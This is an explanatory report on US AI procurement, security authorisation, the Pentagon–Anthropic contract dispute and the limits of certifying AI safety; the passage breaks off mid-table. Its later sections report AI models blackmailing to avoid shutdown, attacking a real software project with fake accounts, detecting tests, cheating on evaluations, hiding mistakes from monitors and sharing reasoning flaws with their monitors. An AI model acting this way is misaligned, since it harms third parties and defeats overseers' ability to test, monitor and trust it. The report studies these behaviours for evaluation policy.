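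An agency looking for a pass mark might turn to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the best-known federal document on the subject. The framework organises the work under four headings. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the system's purpose and the people it affects, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers the response to the risks found. In the IRS case, the inspector general cited the framework's advice to match resources to risk and to prioritise systems trained on sensitive data such as Social Security numbers.

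Levy and Perl found that the framework sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. It is still useful as a checklist, because a team that works through it is less likely to forget the people the system might harm.

Congress called for a voluntary framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which suits NIST. The agency does measurement work and brings companies, researchers and other agencies together to agree on standards, but it has no general power to inspect companies, ban products or fine anyone. Companies share information with NIST partly because it is not their regulator, and this helps it learn how new technology fails. Someone else has to make its advice binding, such as a regulator through a rule or an agency through a contract.

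GAO lists a legal requirement for NIST to support technical standards that make AI more accurate, robust and secure. An agency usually supports a standard by sending experts to the committee that writes it, rather than by issuing the standard on its own.

### Waiting for consensus standards

Federal law also encourages agencies to rely on those committees. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. In these bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), companies, governments and other experts negotiate the text of a standard. OMB's Circular A-119, which implements the law, requires an agency to explain why if it writes its own standard when a suitable consensus standard exists.

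The policy has worked well for products like electrical plugs. Agencies don't have to invent specifications that industry already has, and suppliers don't have to build a separate version for the government. It works less well when no suitable standard exists. An ISO standard typically takes about three years to write, while frontier models change every few months.

The law lets an agency write its own test when the standards committees have produced nothing suitable, or when using their standard would be impractical. But an agency with few AI specialists has good reasons to wait. Writing a test takes expertise and invites complaints from vendors, and a later consensus standard might make the work redundant.

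GAO also lists a requirement that agencies follow standards developed for AI, but that requirement can only be as demanding as the standards that exist.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an AI standard that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the way an organisation runs its AI work. An auditor from a certification body checks, among other things, whether the company has an AI policy, has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, manages its data and suppliers, audits itself and corrects its mistakes. ISO itself does not issue the certificates.

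The certificate applies to the organisation and activities named in its scope. A vendor of the disability-claims tool could obtain one for its software division. An agency could then reasonably expect that the company keeps records of changes and investigates complaints, both of which help when a model goes wrong.

The certificate would not show how many valid claims the tool refuses, because ISO/IEC 42001 contains no accuracy threshold and the company sets its own objectives and risk criteria. A bicycle-helmet factory could likewise have its quality management certified without the auditor drop-testing a helmet. The claims tool would still need a separate test of its decisions.

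The mistake is easy to make because "ISO certified" appears next to the product's name in sales material. A procurement officer should ask for the certificate's scope and for separate test results on the version the agency is buying.

### Sorting the 94 requirements

A government with 94 AI requirements might seem to have enough rules already. GAO's list shows that many of them concern paperwork and institutions.

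Some requirements are reporting duties, such as that agencies must inventory their AI uses every year and that OMB must brief congressional committees on how it is protecting government data in AI contracts. Others are organisational. Each agency must have a Chief AI Officer, the larger agencies had to publish an AI strategy, and the Commerce Department must maintain an advisory committee. A White House committee is also still required to give technical advice to the National Council for the American Worker, although that council no longer exists.

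Fewer of the listed duties concern how a system behaves. Agencies must ensure that contracts for large language models comply with the President's "unbiased AI principles", but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is unbiased. M-25-21 requires testing before deployment but doesn't set a score that systems must reach. GAO's summary of the 94 duties mentions no numerical pass mark for any system, although a summary could leave one out.

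The total also overstates how much falls on the agencies that use AI, because 35 of the 94 requirements belong to the Executive Office of the President, OMB, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and its advisory committee. Most of these 35 involve writing guidance, coordinating other bodies or reporting.

Reporting duties are useful because the inventories let people outside Health and Human Services see that it had labelled only two uses as high-impact. But agencies have been slow to meet even their reporting duties. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on meeting their AI requirements, including fixing incomplete and inaccurate inventories. By July 2025, three agencies had implemented a total of four recommendations.

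### CAISI's tests and the June 2026 order

NIST does test frontier models, through CAISI. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute under the Biden administration, and the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. It focuses on capabilities that could threaten national security, such as helping carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model that does badly in its tests.

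CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek produced results that would help an agency choose between models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. But CAISI had no maximum rate for passing. An agency that wanted to exclude models above 10% would have to specify that limit and the exact test in its own purchasing rules.

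A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary government access to frontier models before their release. The government then used its compulsory export-control powers. Critics argue that the combination amounts to a licensing system without published criteria.

Their argument doesn't depend on whether the order is called voluntary, because a developer that knows the government can restrict its model may feel unable to refuse a test. The developer also cannot check its model in advance against unpublished criteria, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are treating two companies alike. There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, because a full list of dangerous questions would help attackers as well as developers. The government could still publish which capabilities it tests for, how it scores them, what result would lead it to intervene and how a company can appeal.

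## Why security approval and contract terms do not certify safety

A chatbot can have a security approval and a vendor with a government contract and still give dangerous advice. An official must sign the security approval for the brigade's planning chatbot before anyone may switch it on, but the chatbot doesn't have to pass an AI-specific test. Its vendor also has a government contract, which many buyers would take as a sign that somebody has vetted the product.

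### Security, safety and alignment

Security means keeping attackers from stealing a system's data, tampering with the system or shutting it down. Safety concerns harm from the system's use, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Alignment is how closely a system pursues the aims that its developers and legitimate users intend, including in untested situations.

Suppose a chatbot is secure: it runs on a locked military network, only cleared staff can log in, and hackers the army hired to test it have failed to break in. It is still unsafe, because it sometimes confuses two villages with similar names when it drafts an order, and a tired officer might not notice before artillery fires on the wrong one. It is also misaligned. The staff wanted honest criticism, but its developer trained it on ratings from officers who gave higher marks to answers that agreed with them, so it learned to praise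 whatever plan the commander seems to favour. Correcting the village names would not stop the flattery, and better encryption would fix neither problem.

Security and safety overlap because an attacker who plants false examples in the training data can make a model unsafe. Security testers therefore catch some dangerous behaviour, but they are less likely to catch behaviour that no attacker caused.

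### What an authority to operate examines

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) explains how to apply the ordinary security process to AI. The system's owner first rates how much damage would follow if someone read its information, altered it or made it unavailable. The security team then selects safeguards, such as access controls and monitoring, from a government catalogue. Assessors check the safeguards and pass the evidence to an authorising official, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If engineers can't fix a serious weakness, the official can refuse to sign or approve the system with a written plan for dealing with the weakness.

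The evidence about the model itself includes where it came from, how its developer trained it, and the results of scans and security tests. It should also include the developer's test results, so the official may well see how accurate the model is. An official who saw poor results could refuse to sign, but the guide gives no threshold for refusing. It states that it "does not establish AI system performance expectations" and refers readers to CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit. It adds that CDAO and system owners will "likely need" to set thresholds for how well a model must work.

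A DoD authorisation has traditionally lasted up to three years, and security staff must review the safeguards at least once a year. Adding a new model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorisation, although the security team must assess the model and the authorising official can require a new authorisation. This is reasonable for security because the network's defences haven't changed, but for safety purposes a chatbot with a new model is close to a new product.

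The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets agencies reuse security assessments of commercial cloud services instead of each repeating the work. An independent assessor normally checks the provider's safeguards, but each agency's authorising official must still approve the agency's use of the service. DoD accepts a FedRAMP authorisation as sufficient for public information but requires extra safeguards for more sensitive material. The authorisation has traditionally had no fixed end date, as long as the provider keeps up its monitoring and passes a yearly assessment.

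Anthropic's AI model, Claude, held some of the strongest of these approvals. In June 2025 it received authorisation at FedRAMP's High level and at DoD's Impact Levels 4 and 5, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These are the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. DoD had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Yet Anthropic maintained that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Both judgements could be right, because the security assessors had not assessed whether Claude could choose targets.

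### What Congress ordered in the 2026 defence act

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains two sections on AI security. One of them, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave DoD until 16 June 2026 to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. The policy must cover attacks specific to AI, such as jailbreaks (wording that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model will read). It must also include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. However, those standards are meant to protect systems "against corruption and unauthorized manipulation", so a chatbot that flatters commanders because of how its developer trained it could meet them.

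The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) goes further. It requires DoD to develop a framework of security practices for the AI it acquires, then amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow them. The framework must build on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses how well defence contractors protect certain sensitive information. The strictest requirements are for the most capable AI. DoD must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

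Section 1513 covers source code, training data, the numerical parameters of trained models, and software for evaluating whether a model is trustworthy. Contractors will therefore have to protect their evaluation software from theft, but the section does not require them to run it or to reach any score. Performance standards come under section 1533, which orders a separate framework for assessing models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

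It is unclear whether DoD has issued the policy or the framework. Ferraro (2026) notes in *CMMC For AI?* that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It requires only a status update to Congress, also due on 16 June. Section 1512 required a report on DoD's current practices by 31 August. The update and the report both go to congressional committees, so DoD could have delivered them on time without publishing them.

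DoD has made some of its existing AI security guidance binding. The tailoring guide predates the act and is mostly advisory. But MeriTalk reports that under the September 2026 instruction on AI-assisted programming, teams developing proprietary software may use only AI tools that were built to the guide's security requirements and have formal security approval. The vendor must also guarantee by contract that it won't share the government's data and prompts or use them to train public models, and must let designated officials audit how the tool is used. DoD could do this fairly easily because the instruction only had to refer to an existing guide.

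### Why security rules came first

When Congress wrote section 1513, it could tell DoD to extend existing security practices to AI. NIST had already published a catalogue of security controls, assessors already knew how to check them, and DoD's contracts already had clauses requiring contractors to protect information. Congress could not have done the same for the accuracy of a targeting aid. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026).

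Security controls are also easier to check because many of them concern what an organisation does. An assessor can check a list of accounts to see whether the company has closed those of former employees. A tester needs hundreds of trials, and an expert to judge each answer, to find out whether a chatbot gives good advice. But the easier check provides weaker assurance, because attackers sometimes break into systems with every required control in place, and an authorisation does not quantify that risk.

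Security standards for AI models are less settled than those for networks. In 2024 DoD's chief information security officer, David McKeown, described the department's first set of AI security controls as "a little bit more vague" than usual, but "a start", Federal News Network reported. An assessor can verify that a chatbot's traffic is encrypted, but measuring how well the chatbot resists jailbreaks raises the same problems as measuring safety, because someone has to choose the attacks and decide how many may succeed.

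Even with these advantages, security rules were slow to become enforceable. CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020, and DoD finalised it only in autumn 2025. Ferraro notes that many contractors were still unprepared. A certification scheme for AI safety would start with fewer advantages and could easily take longer.

### What a contract can carry

An agency can write a test into its own contract without waiting for such a scheme. The agency buying the disability-claims tool could specify that it will run the software on 299 valid claims the vendor has never seen, and pay only if the tool recommends approving all of them. The clause would specify who has to pass the test and what happens if they fail. But it would bind only that vendor, and other agencies would have to negotiate their own clauses.

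OMB's purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, directs agencies to include contract terms on testing, risk management, privacy and data ownership, and strongly encourages them to define their needs by the results they want. When agencies run independent evaluations, they should use data that the vendor cannot access and that resembles the data in real use. But in GAO's summary of the memorandum, agencies "should" complete security authorisation before deployment, while they are "encouraged" to test before awarding the contract. An agency could therefore buy a tool before finding out how well it works.

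OMB's December 2025 memo M-26-04 requires agencies to write the President's "unbiased AI principles" into their contracts for large language models and to ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy and a description of the model. An official can easily check whether a vendor has handed over the documents, but there is still no agreed way to measure whether a model follows the principles.

GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies and found that vendors sometimes introduced AI when the agency had no specific AI requirements. For example, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a customer-service chatbot that GSA had not asked for. VA acquired medical software that came with AI capabilities. GAO did not choose a representative sample, so these cases don't show how common this is.

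Buying this way quickly gives agencies new capabilities that they might have taken years to specify. But GAO warns that leaving out AI terms increases the risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", in which a system becomes less reliable over time. The buying agency also has no agreed measure for rejecting the chatbot if it gives bad answers.

Adding requirements after a contract is awarded can be difficult. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to acquire generative AI that helped write disaster plans, because a new contract would have taken too long. Officials then found that the terms did not let them require the vendor to test the tool after the award. The early contracts for Maven lacked clear requirements, so the officials who run it could not hold vendors accountable for their weekly deliveries. They are now adding metrics and performance requirements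 before they award the next contracts.

Writing good contract terms also requires expertise that agencies often lack. Officials working on VA's system for assessing benefits claims said they had struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too few technical experts. Officials at all the agencies GAO selected said they would benefit from vetted contract terms.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

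The best-known dispute over AI contract terms concerns what the military may do with a model. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for DoD allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The California court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how DoD used the model.

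In autumn 2025 DoD told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every DoD contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but refused to remove the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

In late February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to comply. If it refused, DoD would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic still refused. On 27 February the President ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products,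 and in March DoD designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws.

Neither side's preferred contract term set a standard for performance. "Any lawful use" would settle what DoD was allowed to do with Claude, but not whether Claude could do it well. Anthropic's limits ruled out autonomous warfare without specifying what test result would show that Claude was ready for it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not ready, based on the company's own training and testing. With an agreed test for autonomous targeting, the two sides could have checked that claim instead of bargaining over it.

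### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and won in one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion that the California court had not reviewed.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 USC 3252 | 41 USC 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
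| Does Anthropic pose it? | No, because the law targets covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms | Yes, DoD had "ample support" for its conclusion |
| Free speech | DoD punished the company for its criticism | DoD reacted to a refused contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion stands |

The difference between the two laws explains part of the disagreement, but the courts also interpreted DoD's motives differently.

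The courts also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has over Claude. DoD first argued that the company could disable or alter the model during a military operation, but it later dropped the claim that Anthropic had a back door. The California court noted that a deployed model does not change by itself, and that DoD and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also relied on occasions when Claude refused government requests. In one instance, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic later helped resolve the problem.

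Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two judges at the May hearing called Claude "unpredictable" and a "black box". Both descriptions apply to any large language model, including whichever one replaces Claude. The majority worried more specifically that Claude might not perform as the military needed and intended. That is largely a question of alignment, and testers could have gathered evidence on it by giving Claude several hundred realistic military tasks and counting the refusals. A supply chain law lets DoD exclude a company, but it does not set a refusal rate that every company's model must meet.

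The exclusion was still in force in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

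### Who should set the limits

DoD's main argument is that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that suppliers should not be able to add their own restrictions. Its practical concern is that a commander under attack can't wait for a vendor to answer the phone. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, said that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders told DoD it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael also told CNBC in November 2026 that a model is of little use to a supply chain full of weapons developers if companies may not use it for weapons development.

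Anthropic accepted that DoD makes military decisions. It said that its proposed limits came from its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from doubts about DoD's military expertise, and that the technology was not reliable enough for some uses. On surveillance, it argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit because AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help DoD move to another supplier, and the California court agreed that DoD was free to choose one.

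Anthropic's limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans raise different problems. Whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous warfare is partly a factual question, and a good test could show that Anthropic was too cautious or that DoD was too confident. DoD's directive on autonomous weapons requires rigorous testing but sets no numerical threshold. Mass surveillance of Americans is mainly a question of law and values, and the objection to it would be stronger if a model identified people perfectly.

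DoD has a good case that the limits on its operations should not depend on which company supplies the software. This supports public rules that apply to every supplier, but "any lawful use" terms only remove the limits set by individual suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that DoD had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns. If so, limits that exist only in Anthropic's contract disappear when DoD switches to one of those vendors.

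Congress could set limits that bind DoD regardless of which model it buys. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would ban using AI and autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than several other bills that Democratic senators have proposed.

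## Whether safety and alignment can be certified yet

A public rule on how safe every supplier's model must be needs a test that every model can take. There is a serious argument that nobody could write such a test today for the safety or alignment of a general-purpose model. The argument starts from five things that certification needs:

- a property that people can state precisely
- test conditions that represent real use
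- behaviour in the test that predicts behaviour in service
- a system that stays the same after the test
- an affordable way to put a limit on rare, severe failures

A bicycle helmet has all five. The tester knows what to measure, a steel anvil is a fair substitute for a road, and the helmet can't detect that it is being tested. The factory can keep making the same shell, and drop-testing a few dozen more helmets costs little. According to the argument, a general-purpose model has none of the five.

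### Stating the property

Alignment depends on what people intend, and they can disagree about that. Suppose the brigade asks an AI agent (a model that can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks) how much fuel a unit has, but the agent does not have permission to open the unit's database. Some officers would want the agent to stop and report the problem, while others would want it to look for the figure elsewhere.

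A list of forbidden behaviours would be easier to test, but researchers keep finding more behaviours to add. In 2025 they reported that models in fictional scenarios would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) described four more kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, and a standard written in 2025 to cover blackmail could have missed all four.

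People can define and measure parts of alignment. OpenAI, for example, looked for working notes in which a model instructed its next session to hide mistakes or other bad behaviour. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that the company found such instructions in 2.15% of the notes it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% for the later GPT-6 Astra. An agency could limit that rate, although it would not include cases that OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect.

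Attitude to risk can also be measured. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 game tokens and a guaranteed amount that varied from 5 to 15. They repeated each choice 50 times to find the amount at which a model switched from the gamble to the guarantee. GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6 tokens, so it gave up expected winnings for certainty. GPT-5.6 switched at about 9.5, which the researchers count as risk-neutral.

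Mikaelson and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant changes affected the answer. Showing all the choices together instead of one at a time moved the switching point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by about 1.5 tokens, but did not move those of three rival models. This measurement is well defined and repeatable, but the buyer still has to decide how cautious a model should be, and the researchers warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent. There is also no agreed way to combine such scores into a verdict on alignment.

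### Representing real use

A tester can draw a random sample of past disability-claims files, but cannot sample questions that the brigade's staff have not yet asked their chatbot.

A good average score can hide how often a model gets some version of an easy question wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), all at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the lowest of them scored 80.5%.

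Random errors could explain much of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose errors are random, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower figure doesn't necessarily indicate a hidden defect in the models, but it is closer to the experience of someone who asks similar questions all day. Neither figure is an error rate for office work, because Google built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. This makes the test harder for models than an ordinary set of easy questions.

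Agents make the problem worse because they partly create their own inputs. In June 2026 DoD launched Agent Network, which is meant to use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, and promised "rigorous testing". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined what such testing could establish. It reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that testers can specify the inputs in advance and that a system will repeat its behaviour.

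Richard and colleagues concluded that agents weaken all eight. An agent chooses which sources to search while it works, and a tester has to judge the whole chain of actions instead of one answer. Small error rates also compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 20 steps without an error only 82% of the time. Richard and colleagues reviewed documents and interviewed experts but did not test an agent, so their work shows where test results could mislead DoD but not by how much.

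An agency can avoid much of this by certifying a use instead of a model. The brigade might certify its chatbot only for summarising daily fuel reports written in a standard form. A tester could then sample last year's reports, as with the claims files. A narrow certificate can also exclude tasks the model is known to do badly. In Google's test, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a certificate that covers only text would exclude those failures.

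The drawback is that the certificate would not cover anything else the staff ask. Staff with a good chatbot will be tempted to use it for other work, so the brigade would need software that blocks, or at least records, such requests. This reply also works less well for Agent Network, because commanders want agents partly for situations that nobody planned for.

### Whether test behaviour predicts service behaviour

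A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The best evidence on this problem comes from an accident in July 2026, when the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network with access to the real internet. UK AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos 5 model was responsible for nine of the ten, out of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code.

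Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to test whether other models would do the same (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Each exercise had an authorised target, and the researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why a model held back.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
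|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last three models would pass a standard that allowed attacks in fewer than 1% of runs. But GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack more often with better tools.

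Newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The experiment did not settle the cause of this difference.

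Test awareness could also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and a model that believes its victims are imaginary might attack more often than it would in reality. Because test awareness can push the score up or down, no safety margin will reliably correct for it. A standard could allow for it with a stricter threshold if it always made models look better.

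Asking the model what it would do is not a good substitute, because its answers can make it look safer than it is. In one experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's notes on the job to include 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When they asked, the model usually said that an attack would cause real harm, but it attacked every time they let it continue the job. Even after they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

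A vendor can also train a model to do well on a particular test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn, et al., 2026) describes experiments on this at Anthropic, using older Claude models and the fictional dilemmas that had led to blackmail. Training on situations that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, almost never blackmailed anyone after such training but still misbehaved in situations unlike the ones it was trained on.

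Training a model to give people thoughtful advice on ethical dilemmas did carry over. When Anthropic tried this, the test score improved just as much with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a separate assessment. This is encouraging for alignment research. It also suggests that, to catch a vendor that trains to the test, the examiner should hold back a different kind of test as well as new questions of the same kind.

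Capability test scores can also be misleading because models may cheat. UK AISI reported that every model it had examined for cheating attempted to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. A model that finds the answer key can score high on a planning test without being good at planning.

Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. UK AISI simulated a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models in the simulation considered that they might be in a test substantially less often than in an earlier tool. Testers can also measure how often a model suspects a test, and treat the test as inconclusive if the rate is high. This check will miss some cases because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

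For now, failing an alignment test is much more informative than passing one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model had noted that it was in a simulation, because Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that real people were simulated. An agency can therefore use these tests to reject a model, but a pass is not enough to certify one. This problem hardly affects narrow AI. The vehicle-marking program cannot recognize that it is being tested, and unrepresentative photographs are a much bigger threat to its test results.

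### Keeping the system the same

A certificate applies to one version of a model, and the next version can behave very differently. In the simulated hacking exercises, the attack rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. For OpenAI's models it rose, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's newer models were less safe than its older ones, at least on this test, so officials can't assume that the latest version is at least as safe as the last.

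An agent can also change without an update. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with a memory is not quite the same system from one week to the next, because it carries over stored information. It may also call on other agents added after the test.

Change after approval is the easiest part of the argument to answer. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains that most AI models do not learn by themselves once they are in use. An agency can run a numbered version on its own servers, erase the agent's memory every night, and rerun the tests before it accepts an update. If the vendor hosts the model, the contract can forbid changes without notice. Aviation and medicine also have ways to handle software changes after approval.

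An agency that freezes a model goes without improvements while it retests, and an agent whose memory is erased every night is less useful. Richard and colleagues suggest giving each piece of evidence an expiry condition and a named owner, so that somebody keeps deciding whether to field the system. This seems sensible, but only if the owner can switch the system off when the evidence expires. The IRS kept using tax systems whose paperwork was missing or out of date.

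### Limiting rare, severe failures

Showing that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes thousands of trials without a failure, and a catastrophe might be unacceptable even at one in a million. Searching records of past use is cheaper than running new trials. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the largest such search. The company first scanned about 141,000 records of runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents in which the model broke into real systems. It later found a fourth in records that the first scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

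These numbers give about one incident per 47,000 records in the first scan and one per 120 million in the last. Both calculations are correct, but most of the 481 million records probably came from work where a break-in was unlikely or impossible. In UK AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 acted without authority in about one run in five. No single failure rate for a general-purpose model can summarise such different conditions, and a vendor that chooses which records to count can lower the rate by including more work where failure was unlikely.

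The trials may not be independent either. Mediafax reports that some OpenAI models in training passed messages between separate runs through an internal software store, and that OpenAI thinks this may undermine the assumption of independence.

An agency that can't show that failures are rare enough can try to make them less severe. An AI agent with no route to the internet can't attack a stranger's software project, however badly aligned it is. Engineers can test this limit by trying to get through it, without understanding the model. Without such a test, people may assume a limit is in place when it isn't. In the four incidents Anthropic studied, the evaluators had told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

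Monitoring adds a second layer, and many AI safety researchers now favour combining several imperfect layers over trying to build one perfect one. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail together. Two monitors that each miss 1% of a model's dangerous actions will both miss one in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but one in 100 if they miss the same actions. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether alignment techniques fail independently or share weaknesses.

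A model and its monitor can share a weakness. In a separate incident, Mythos 5 convinced itself with bad arguments that its actions were acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because it would have accepted the same arguments. An agency that relies on two layers should therefore test them together, on cases where the first has already failed.

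Limits on authority work best when a system doesn't need much authority. The fuel-report chatbot can do its job without being able to send anything. An autonomous drone has to be able to fire a weapon, so its designers can restrict where and when it fires but cannot remove the possibility of a severe failure.

### Building an assurance case

None of these replies is enough alone, so officials need a way to combine them. Engineers often use an assurance case, which Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at CDAO, define as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a claim is true. Their paper, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, proposes the method for DoD's AI.

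An assurance case consists of a claim about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence that testers have observed, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim. The argument is easy to forget because people tend to assume that a good test result needs no explanation.

Suppose the brigade wants to use its chatbot to summarise daily fuel reports. A clerk checks each summary against the report before it goes to the commander. The main claim is that the commander will miss fewer than one fuel shortage in 200 (the numbers in this example are invented). The brigade supports this claim with four smaller ones.

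| Smaller claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
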